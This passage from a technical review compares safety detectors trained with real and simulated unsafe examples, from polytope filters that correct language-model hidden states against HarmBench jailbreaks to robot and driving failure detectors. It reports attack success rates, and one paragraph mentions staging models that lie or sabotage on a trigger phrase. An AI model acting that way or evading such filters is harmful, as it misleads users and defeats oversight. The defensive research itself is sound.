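where κ is a margin and z is a facet assigned to that text. A safe text must satisfy every limit by at least κ, while an unsafe one only has to break its assigned limit by at least κ. In the driving example, take the facet x + y ≤ 11 and a margin of 1. The safe driver at (5,5) and the unsafe one at (7,7) both have a penalty of zero. An unsafe driver at (5.5, 5.5) has a penalty of 1, which pushes the facet inwards until the penalty for (5,5) stops it.

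This training wouldn't work with safe data alone. Without unsafe texts, only the safe penalty remains, and the learner can reduce it to zero by setting every weight in φ to zero and every ξ_k to κ, which produces a region that accepts every text.

The method also assigns each unsafe text to a facet that should exclude it, starting with the facet that the text violates most. If a few facets have most of the texts, it picks unsafe texts at random and tries moving them to other facets that they already violate. It keeps a change if the texts become more evenly spread, as measured by entropy, and stops when the entropy reaches half its maximum. With 50 facets, that is equivalent to spreading the texts evenly across only about seven. This may help explain why Chen and colleagues found that many facets were rarely violated during training.

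Before applying the facets, SaP passes the hidden state through a concept encoder, a single layer that produces 16,384 features. The layer replaces negative values with zero and is trained with a penalty that pushes most features to zero. It is meant to separate concepts that share the same numbers in the hidden state. One facet responded strongly to eight of the 14 harm categories in BeaverTails without the encoder, but facets became more specialised when it was added, and one responded mainly to words about bullying. The encoder also reduced the average success rate of seven kinds of attack on Ministral 8B from 51.5% to 1.7%, though it didn't help on the smaller Qwen2 1.5B.

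### Correcting hidden states

If a hidden state breaks one of the limits while the model is writing, SaP searches for the closest state that satisfies them all, and the model continues from there. The search is approximate, using 100 gradient steps that penalise violations, so the corrected state may still be outside the region.

Chen and colleagues tested this on nine kinds of attack, eight of them from HarmBench, a benchmark of attempts to make language models produce harmful text. For each model, they trained SaP on the hidden states from the three HarmBench attacks that worked best against it. They labelled every token of an unsafe response unsafe, including harmless opening words. The table gives the attacks' average success rate. The "ordinary network" is a neural network of similar size that they trained on the same labels and used for the same correction. "Refusal" means the model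 wrote "Sorry" whenever the polytope flagged a token.

| Model | No defence | SaP | Ordinary network | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12.92% | 0.26% | 5.1% | 0.02% |
| Ministral 8B | 55.77% | 3.25% | 40.5% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% | 16.4% | 11.5% |

The average for Qwen2 combines eight attacks that succeeded at most 1.42% of the time with a ninth that succeeded every time, with or without SaP. The ninth is also the only attack that Chen and colleagues never considered for training, so it is the best test of how SaP handles new attacks. SaP reduced its success rate from 60% to 2% on Llama 2 and from 100% to 14% on Ministral.

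The ordinary network classified text more accurately than the polytope on all three models (97.3% versus 91.2% on Llama 2), yet it was a worse defence on average. Chen and colleagues attribute the polytope's advantage to its geometry. The geometry probably helps because correction requires a direction in which to move the hidden state, and a facet gives the same direction in feature space at every point. Following an ordinary network's gradient may lead to a state that the network classifies as safe while the language model goes on writing harmful text.

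Refusal stopped more attacks than correction did, but it reduced Ministral's score on a set of exam questions from 63.4% to 28.5%. If refusals count as wrong answers, the polytope must have wrongly rejected harmless text on more than half of the questions that Ministral would otherwise have got right. With correction, the score was 63.3%. The same polytope was presumably still making these errors, but they no longer lowered the score.

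Chen and colleagues report a different side effect for correction, which made the output incoherent under many attacks, especially for Ministral. Incoherent answers count as failed attacks, so a low attack success rate can mean either that the model refused or that the correction pushed the hidden state to values that ordinary text never produces.

The polytope allows this because its facets are meant to exclude known unsafe text and don't have to enclose the safe text. Enclosing a bounded region in 4,096 dimensions takes at least 4,097 facets, but SaP used at most 60. The concept encoder complicates this count because its features can't be negative, which adds some limits. SaP therefore accepts unfamiliar text unless it falls on the wrong side of a facet learned from labelled harm, whereas Trust The Typical rejects any text unlike its safe examples.

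### Are two planes enough?

Chen and colleagues saw little improvement in text filtering beyond about 30 facets. Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, trained a separate classifier for each BeaverTails category and concluded that two planes are enough for 12 of the 14 categories on Qwen3.5-9B. One category has no result, so the count should be 12 of 13. Accuracy was between about 95% and 99%.

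They replaced the concept encoder with a sparse autoencoder, which must also be able to reconstruct the original hidden state from its features. They then grouped the unsafe texts into clusters and used one plane per cluster. They chose the number of clusters using the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are. This score isn't defined for a single cluster, so the procedure can't return fewer than two.

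Two planes classify these texts well, but Uehara and colleagues didn't try every number on the 9B model, so we don't know whether two work better than one or five. Chen and colleagues had already reached 93.7% on drug-related text with a single facet. On Qwen2 1.5B, the shortcut sometimes reduced accuracy. For texts about child abuse, two planes scored 83.3%, while five planes with random starting directions scored 93.1%.

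All of these accuracy figures come from test texts from the same dataset as the training texts. In a small moderation test with 482 prompts on Qwen2 1.5B, the polytope raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 82.4% to 84.1%, but it also tripled the share of helpful requests refused, from 3.5% to 10.7%. Uehara and colleagues didn't test their method against attacks.

They also tried cones instead of flat planes. A cone has a tip, an axis and an angle between the axis and the side, and the learner treats texts inside the cone as unsafe. When the angle is 90 degrees, the cone becomes a flat plane. In a test that combined all the categories, 36 cones classified 95.6% of texts correctly, compared with 94.0% for 36 planes. The angle stayed below 90 degrees in 27 of the cones.

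If a cone is narrower than that, the safe region around it isn't convex, because a line between safe texts on opposite sides can pass through the cone. The better result for cones therefore suggests that safe text doesn't form a convex region, but the evidence is weak because Uehara and colleagues attribute the gap partly to scaling, which they had corrected for the cones but not for the planes. Switching language models changed accuracy by about 8 percentage points, so the features probably matter more than the shape of the boundary.

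BarrierSteer (2026) applies a control barrier function to hidden states, which allows a curved boundary and lets the system act before a state breaks a limit. But this method's guarantees in robotics required dense samples, which nobody can collect in 4,096 dimensions.

### What remains of the hull's guarantee

CoCoRL's guarantee relies on choosing at random between safe policies, and it still holds if each policy is a whole chatbot. If two chatbots each give a harmful answer at most once in 1,000 conversations, a service that picks one of them at random for each conversation will also stay within that rate. But a filter has to decide whether a particular answer is harmful, and the guarantee doesn't help with that.

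No such argument exists for single texts, so the convexity of the safe region in hidden-state space is an assumption. A coin toss between two safe texts always gives a safe text, but the point halfway between their hidden states might correspond to a third text, possibly an unsafe one, or to no text at all.

Chen and colleagues support the assumption with the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that language models represent concepts as directions in their hidden states. If a certain kind of harm increases steadily along one direction, a flat boundary is reasonable. Experiments support the hypothesis for many concepts, but Uehara and colleagues point out that other concepts have more complicated shapes. The concept encoder departs from the assumption anyway, because a boundary that is flat in its features need not be flat in the hidden states. Suppose a hidden state were a single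 number h, and the encoder produced the features max(0, h) and max(0, −h). A facet requiring their sum to be at least 1 would accept h ≥ 1 or h ≤ −1 and reject everything in between, so the accepted hidden states would form two separate pieces.

If every true limit is linear in the hidden state, part of the guarantee still holds. The hull of safe hidden states is then conservative, by the same algebra as for policies. SaP lacks even this guarantee, because its facets lie somewhere between the safe and unsafe training texts, not on the hull of the safe ones. Its classification accuracy is 84% to 91%, so it misclassifies many individual texts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a more rigorous theory is missing, and that the existing results on learning polytopes depend on assumptions that are hard to verify in practice.

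Neither Chen and colleagues nor Uehara and colleagues tested a polytope built from safe hidden states alone. In 4,096 dimensions, the convex hull of those states would exclude almost all unsafe text, but it would be useless because it would also exclude almost all new safe text. A more informative experiment would first reduce the hidden state to perhaps ten features, chosen without using unsafe text, and then count the unsafe texts inside the hull and the new safe texts outside it. Many unsafe texts inside would mean either that the safe set isn't convex in those features or that the features leave out something that matters for safety.

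## Can simulated unsafe examples replace real ones?

To find out, an experimenter would train one method three times: on safe examples only, on those plus simulated unsafe examples, and on those plus real unsafe examples. The experimenter would then test all three versions on the same set of real safe and unsafe cases. The test needs safe cases because a detector that rejects everything would catch every unsafe case.

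Suppose each version rejects 5% of the safe cases. The version trained on safe examples alone catches 60% of the unsafe cases, the one trained with simulated unsafe examples catches 75%, and the one trained with real unsafe examples catches 90%. The simulated examples then give half the improvement that real ones do. We need the safe-only version to tell whether the simulated examples helped at all, and the version trained with real ones to tell how much improvement is still missing. None of the robot and driving studies below has all three versions and a real-world test, so each answers only part of the question.

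### Wrong label, wrong place, missing kinds

A simulated unsafe example can actually be safe, like the policy (9,0) in the driving example, and this error mostly causes false rejections. Recordings of real failures can be mislabelled too. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes that some failure classifiers copy the label of a whole run onto every moment in it, which adds a lot of noise. If a robot drops a cup at step 80 of 100, most of the first 79 steps were probably fine.

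A correctly labelled example can also mislead a classifier if it lies in the wrong place. The artificial point at (7,7) was unsafe, but it still led the classifier to accept unsafe policies. For a robot, the right place depends on how that robot tends to fail. An arm that often closes its gripper a centimetre too early needs examples of near misses, and won't learn much from examples of the arm swinging into a wall. *Failing Forward* (2026) describes a robot controller with one action generator trained on successes and another trained on failures, which it uses to steer away from failure. The paper claims that its failure data are closer to the situations the robot encounters under its own policy.

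Finally, the generator may leave out whole kinds of danger. If it varies only tailgating and speeding, none of its examples will show a car running a red light, however many it produces. Suppose the missing kinds make up 20% of real failures, and a detector catches none of them but 95% of the rest. It would catch 76% of real failures, but 95% of those in a test built with the same generator.

A person can check labels by looking at the generated examples, but it is much harder to notice which kinds of unsafe examples are missing, because nothing in the data indicates what was left out.

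### Perturbed driving

*ChauffeurNet* (2018) was an early and influential attempt to make up for the lack of failures in self-driving training data. Its designers trained a network on about 60 days of expert driving, which contained no collisions. They shifted the recorded car off its path, so that in some of the altered examples it hit other vehicles or left the road. They then penalized the network whenever the car's predicted outline overlapped another object or the area beside the road.

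Here the designers knew the rule that a car has crashed if it overlaps another car, so the label doesn't depend on how far the example lies from the expert's driving. This avoids the wrong-label problem that affected several methods in earlier sections.

The paper compares five versions of the network in a simulator, with 20 variations of each difficult situation. When the car started off-centre on the approach to a curve, the version that only imitated the expert never recovered. Adding the perturbed examples, without any new penalties, raised the recovery rate to 50%. This version had no unsafe labels, so the gain came from the examples of how to get back to the lane.

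Passing a parked car was harder. The imitation-only version and the versions with perturbed examples and ordinary penalties all hit it about half the time, while the final version hit it 10% of the time. In training, the final version ignored the expert's behaviour on a random half of the examples, so the penalties had more influence. Earlier versions also had the unsafe examples, but these made little difference until the designers changed how the network used them. Unlike the earlier versions, the final version tried to pass slow cars too aggressively, and in two of the 20 variations it grazed the edge of the road.

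This study includes a version trained only on safe examples and one trained with simulated unsafe examples, but none trained with recorded collisions. The designers also used the final network to drive a real car and report that it behaved as it had in simulation. They didn't test the other versions on the road, so the benefit of the simulated collisions was measured only in the simulator.

### When the simulator is the whole world

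In *ConBaT*, Meng, Vemprala and colleagues (2023) measured how many unsafe examples a learner needs. Their system starts with a policy that imitates safe driving, then adds a critic, a network that scores the safety of each state, much like a control barrier function. When the critic predicts that the next state will be unsafe, the system looks for a small steering change that avoids it.

The critic learns from safe runs and from runs that ended in a crash. Meng and colleagues label only the final state of a crashed run unsafe. They label the early part safe and leave the stretch just before the crash unlabelled, since nobody knows when the crash became unavoidable. They varied the share of the crashed runs used in training and then drove a simulated racing car 128 times:

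| Share of crashed runs used | Test runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| 0% | 128 of 128 |
| 5% | 7 of 128 |
| 10% | 5 of 128 |
| 25% | 2 of 128 |
| 50% | 5 of 128 |
| 100% | 1 of 128 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the first 5%. The differences further down the table are only a few crashes each and could easily be due to chance.

The first row appears to be the original imitation policy with no critic, since its average run length and computing time are identical to that policy's. A fair safe-only version would have a critic trained on safe data, perhaps with unlikely actions as artificial unsafe examples, as in Castañeda and colleagues' method. The table therefore shows that a critic trained on some crashes is far better than no critic, but not how much the crashes add to what a good safe-only method could do.

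A second test used a simulated car with a laser scanner in a map of a real office. With 21 of the 2,131 crashes in the full set, the system beat all but one of the methods Meng and colleagues compared it with, and with 106 it beat them all.

Every training crash came from the same simulator as the test, so for the simulated car these were real unsafe examples. The labels were right, the crashes happened where the car was likely to crash again, and the simulator could produce every kind of danger in the test. The experiment is good evidence that a few real failures can help a lot, but it can't show that simulated failures would help a car on a real road as much.

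Even in the simulator, what the system learned on one track didn't always work on others. It had no collisions on a second track but crashed in 61.7% of its runs on a third. The imitation policy crashed in every run on both new tracks.

*Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2023) tests whether a learner needs both kinds of example. Its method, SIM, sorts its own practice runs into good ones, which earn a high reward and stay within a known cost limit, and bad ones, which exceed the limit or earn too little, so some bad runs are safe. On two simulated tasks, SIM did better with both sets than with either alone.

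In their theory, bad runs alone aren't enough because any policy that avoids all of them fits the data equally well, including one that achieves nothing. Safe examples alone have a similar problem, since a learner that labels everything safe fits them perfectly.

When the learner has both sets, it can keep the good behaviour and remove the bad. Hoang and colleagues illustrate this with four routes. The starting policy takes three of them with probability 1/6 each and the fourth with probability 1/2. One of the less common routes has a cost of 4, which is over the limit, and a reward of 3, which is below average. Dropping it and scaling up the others gives probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. The average reward rises from 3.5 to 3.6, and the average cost falls from about 1.8 to 1.4. (The paper gives 2 and 1.6 for the costs, but these don't match its own table.)

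SIM's unsafe examples are close to ideal. SIM labels every run correctly using the known cost limit, and the runs come from the current policy, so they stay relevant as the policy changes. But the policy has to behave unsafely throughout training to produce them. Hoang and colleagues trained the starting policy with a looser cost limit, partly to produce more unsafe runs. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real robot it would cause the unsafe behavior the method is meant to prevent.

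### Failures made from successful recordings

A real test is much easier with robot arms, because a robot that drops a block on a laboratory table does little harm. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, trained a failure detector without collecting any natural failures for training. The detector, also called Guardian, is a vision-language model that takes a written instruction and images from before and after an action, and classifies whether the robot carried out the instruction.

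Pacaud and colleagues created failure examples by altering successful ones. In a simulator, they changed the robot's actions, for example by leaving the gripper open or moving it slightly off target. For real recordings, they kept the robot's movements and either changed the instruction so that it no longer matched what the robot had done, or replaced the final picture with the first one so that nothing seemed to have happened.

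They then trained the same model on each set and on both together. The scores below are accuracies, and the last column is the average over three benchmarks of real recordings that weren't used in training.

| Training failures | Simulator failures | Altered real recordings | Real benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Simulator only | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Altered recordings only | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
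| Both | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

Each set alone raised accuracy by 17 points on failures made in the same way but barely changed accuracy on the real benchmarks. Testing only on simulated failures would therefore have made either set look very effective. Together, the two sets raised accuracy on the real benchmarks by 11 points. Variety probably explains much of this gain, since a shortcut that works on one set is unlikely to work on the other. But the combined set was also larger, and Pacaud and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the amount of data.

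One of the three benchmarks, UR5-Fail, slightly overstates the method's performance. Its execution failures come from a robot running on its own, but Pacaud and colleagues generated its planning failures with the same procedure they used for training. Guardian scored 0.89 on the planning half and 0.77 on the execution half. GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model with no such training, also scored 0.77 on the execution half.

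Guardian's best result comes from a real robot arm that could retry an action when the detector reported a failure. Without a detector, the arm completed 34 of 60 ordinary trials and 9 of 60 in which a person moved or swapped objects. With the untrained model as detector, it completed 28 and 25, so the model's mistakes made the arm less successful in ordinary trials. Training the model on artificial failures, which produced Guardian, raised the figures to 44 and 38. The study doesn't include a version trained on real failures, which might have done better still.

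A later, broader test gave less favorable results. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) collected 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources and tested 13 detectors on them. About three quarters of the failures had happened naturally. On failures made by altering successful recordings, as in its own training data, Guardian was the best of the 13, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85. On the six real-robot sources with natural failures, it scored between 0.50 and 0.74, where guessing would give 0.50. Gemini 3 Flash, a general model from Google, scored higher than Guardian on all six.

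A possible reason, according to Navasardyan and colleagues, is that a detector can learn to spot any trace that a procedure leaves in every failure it makes. For example, simulating a failure by replacing the last picture with the first produces two identical pictures. When a real robot fumbles a block, the pictures differ because its arm has moved and the block may have shifted slightly. The simulated example is correctly labeled as a failure but doesn't look like a real one.

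They also compared five specialised detectors with the general models they were built from, and all five performed worse. This seems to contradict Pacaud and colleagues, who found an improvement on all three of their benchmarks. The most likely explanation is that the training improves performance on robots and tasks similar to the training data but worsens it on less similar ones.

Real training data didn't prevent this. ViFailback-8B was trained on failures recorded on a real robot, but it averaged only 0.59. According to Pacaud and colleagues, those recordings covered one type of robot and a single camera view. A narrow set of real examples can leave out as many kinds of failure as a simulator does.

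Two of the specialised detectors labelled nearly everything a failure. One of them, RoboFAC-7B, caught every case in a source that contained only failures, but its average balanced accuracy was 0.51. A study that reported only the share of failures caught would have ranked it first on that source.

### Reusing recorded failures

A generator can also start from real failures and produce more. In *FailureGen*, Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala (2026) did this for a two-armed robot that picks up a reel of electronic parts, passes it from one arm to the other and stacks it. They combined the robot's motion from a recorded failure with the opening scene of a successful run. A world model, which predicts video from a starting picture and a sequence of movements, then generated what would happen next.

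Santhosh and colleagues used vision-language models and human reviewers to label each video by what it showed, rather than assuming that a failed motion would also lead to a failure in the new scene. They kept 75 of the 108 videos as failures. Six of these showed a different failure from the intended one, so labelling them by intention would have been wrong.

They compared a detector trained on 66 real runs, 29 of them failures, with one trained on the same runs plus the 75 generated failures. The test was a separate session with the real robot:

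| Training | Failures detected | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No special training | 25 of 36 | 41 of 41 |
| Real runs | 28 of 36 | 5 of 41 |
| Real and generated runs | 33 of 36 | 0 of 41 |

Adding the generated videos improved both figures, which is encouraging, but the evidence is weak. Even if the augmented detector caught every failure that the other one did, five extra detections and no losses would happen by chance about 6% of the time. The same is true of the five false alarms. Santhosh and colleagues also trained a second detector on the same real runs, using fewer negative examples and a shorter training schedule, and it detected only 21 failures. These training changes therefore made a bigger difference than adding the generated videos. The team also corrected some test labels after inspecting false alarms, which could favour whichever detector's alarms they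 inspected.

The study doesn't show whether generated failures could replace real ones, because it didn't include a version trained on generated failures without the real ones. Such a version would be hard to interpret anyway, because the world model had trained on the real failures and every generated failure took its motion from one of them. The method puts known failures in new surroundings but isn't designed to discover new kinds of failure. The test didn't reveal this weakness, since Santhosh and colleagues left out a run in which the robot dropped the reel during transport because that failure wasn't on their list.

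When the comparison was repeated on three other tasks with two sizes of model, accuracy improved in five of the six cases. On the task of opening a drawer, putting a can inside and closing it, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 84.4% to 97.0%. On placing a vial and a test tube in a rack, the smaller model stayed at 58.5%, and the larger one rose only from 49.6% to 54.1%.

The published figures are all consistent with a test that had eight failures for every success, in which no version raised a false alarm. On such a test, a detector that called everything a failure would score 88.9%, so the rack results are very poor. The results also can't show whether generated failures reduce false alarms, because no version raised any.

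Enough real failures can sometimes be recorded that none need to be simulated. *SAFE* (2025) collected 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks with a real arm, or 390 failures in all. Its detector uses the internal features of the robot's control model to learn when a run is going wrong. The failures were not staged, so they are examples of how that robot actually fails.

They also tested the detector in simulation on tasks it hadn't seen. On average, it had a 78.0% chance of rating a random failure as more suspicious than a random success, compared with 81.4% on familiar tasks. The learned scores behind FAIL-Detect, which originally used only successful runs, reached at most 71.0% on new tasks. However, the researchers had adapted those scores to learn from failures as well, so this result doesn't compare safe-only data with data that includes failures. They also say it is unclear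 whether a detector trained in simulation would work on a real robot.

### Images and text

Researchers who build image classifiers also choose between real and simulated outliers. In outlier exposure, they train the classifier on its usual images and on real images of other things. They train it to assign equal probability to every class for these outliers, so with ten classes the ideal output is 10% for each. In outlier synthesis, they generate the outliers, either as images or as points in the network's feature space just outside the known classes.

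A real photograph is not necessarily a real unsafe example. If a camera has to spot cracked bottles on a production line, a photograph of a zebra is no more a real unsafe example than a drawing would be, because the camera will never see a zebra. The photograph is also as far from the boundary as the point at (20,20) in the driving example. A generated picture of a bottle with a hairline crack would be closer to the boundary, as long as the crack looks like a real one. The third version in a fair comparison would need photographs of bottles that cracked on that production line.

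A language model can write harmful prompts and answers in any quantity. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, for example, are trained on text that a language model writes to match a list of permitted and forbidden content. The list makes the labels fairly reliable and is easy to extend, but it limits which kinds of harm the training data contain. If all the harmful examples come from a generator and all the safe ones from people, a filter may also learn to recognise the generator's style instead of harm. Producing both kinds with the same generator removes that shortcut.

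Whether the harmful text is real or simulated, a filter needs to be tested on unfamiliar attacks and on harmless requests, because the polytope filters in the previous section had trouble with both.

To train a detector of misbehaviour by language models, researchers can stage the misbehaviour by telling a model to lie, or by training it to sabotage a task when it sees a certain phrase. They then know exactly which answers are bad. But the detector may learn to recognise the instruction or the phrase, neither of which would be present if a model began to deceive people on its own.

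Tests on robots give only weak evidence that staged failures are easier to detect than spontaneous ones. In the results of Navasardyan and colleagues, the 13 detectors had an average balanced accuracy of about 0.67 on two sources in which people made the robot fail on purpose, and about 0.60 on the six real-robot sources with spontaneous failures. The evidence is weak because the tasks also differed, and one of the two staged sources was no easier than the spontaneous ones.

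### How well do the arguments for substitution hold up?

Simulated failures are cheap, plentiful and safe to produce, but the results show that quantity isn't enough. About 18,000 simulator examples greatly improved Guardian's performance on simulator failures but slightly lowered its average on the real benchmarks. Adding a set made differently helped far more.

An engineer can also generate simulated examples near the boundary, where real failures may be rare. This works best when the labels come from something other than the generator. In the 2018 driving network, they came from the geometry of a collision. On Chou and colleagues' grid, they came from the assumption that demonstrators take the best safe route, and the generated examples cut the number of possible unsafe sets from 256 to 3. If an example is labeled unsafe only because it is unlike the safe data, the label is more likely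 to be false the closer the example is to the boundary.

The main argument against substitution is that a detector will miss the kinds of failure its generator doesn't produce. Guardian's drop from 0.85 on altered recordings to 0.50 on some natural failures fits this well. But simulated examples can still be useful, since Guardian helped a real robot on tasks it hadn't trained on. A detector that misses some failures can be worth having for the others, provided that nobody relies on it to catch everything.

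The argument also applies to real data. A set of 21 real crashes can include at most 21 kinds of crash, and it will probably miss the rarest kinds. Engineers who know how a machine works can sometimes fill such a gap by simulating a failure that has never occurred, such as a brake losing pressure on a steep hill.

### Combining a few real cases with many simulated ones

A team with a few real failures doesn't have to choose. If it mixes 30 real cases with 10,000 simulated ones and treats them all equally, however, the real cases make up only 0.3% of the training signal. The team can give them more weight:

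loss = w × (average loss on real cases) + (1 − w) × (average loss on simulated cases)

The driving example gives an idea of how large w should be. Suppose the learner has to estimate the limit on x + y, which is really 10. The simulator always suggests 11, so it has a bias b of 1. Each real case gives an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of 2, so the average of n real cases has a variance of v = 4/n. If the learner combines the two estimates with weight w on the real ones, the expected squared error is

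w²v + (1 − w)²b²

which is smallest when w = b²/(b² + v). With four real cases, v is 1 and the best weight is 0.5. The typical error is then about 0.7 seconds, compared with 1 second for either source alone. With 100 real cases, the best weight is 0.96, and the simulator reduces the typical error only from 0.200 to 0.196.

Simulated examples therefore help most when real ones are scarce, and their influence should shrink as real ones accumulate. But the team needs to know the simulator's bias, b, and can't measure it without real cases.

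### Keeping real cases for testing

Real unsafe cases can be more valuable for testing than for training, because a simulated test has the faults of the generator that produced it. Safe data can't replace them in the test either, because a worse model can score higher on it. The imitation-only version of the 2018 driving network drove far worse than the final version, but it predicted the expert's path more accurately on ordinary expert driving.

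Testing in simulation is still useful for ruling out bad detectors. Navasardyan and colleagues found that the 13 detectors ranked in nearly the same order on simulated and real sources, but simulation understated the differences between their scores.

Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. In Santhosh and colleagues' test, the best version detected 33 of 36 failures, which is consistent with a true detection rate from about 78% to 98%. Having no false alarms in 41 successful runs is consistent with a true false alarm rate of up to about 7%.

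If the team can't spare any real cases from training, it can use cross-validation. It divides the cases into groups, trains on all but one, tests on the group left out, and repeats until it has tested on every group. The team should group cases by kind of failure, because if one recording of a fault is in the training set and another is in the test set, the test measures memory more than detection. The same problem arises when a generated video and the real failure it came from are split between the two sets, which is why Santhosh and colleagues generated videos only from training runs.

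Leaving one kind of failure out of the training data also gives a direct, if imperfect, estimate of how well a detector will catch kinds of failure that the generator missed. If a detector catches 95% of dropped objects when its training includes drops and 40% when it doesn't, its detection rate for failures that nobody thought to simulate will probably be closer to 40%.
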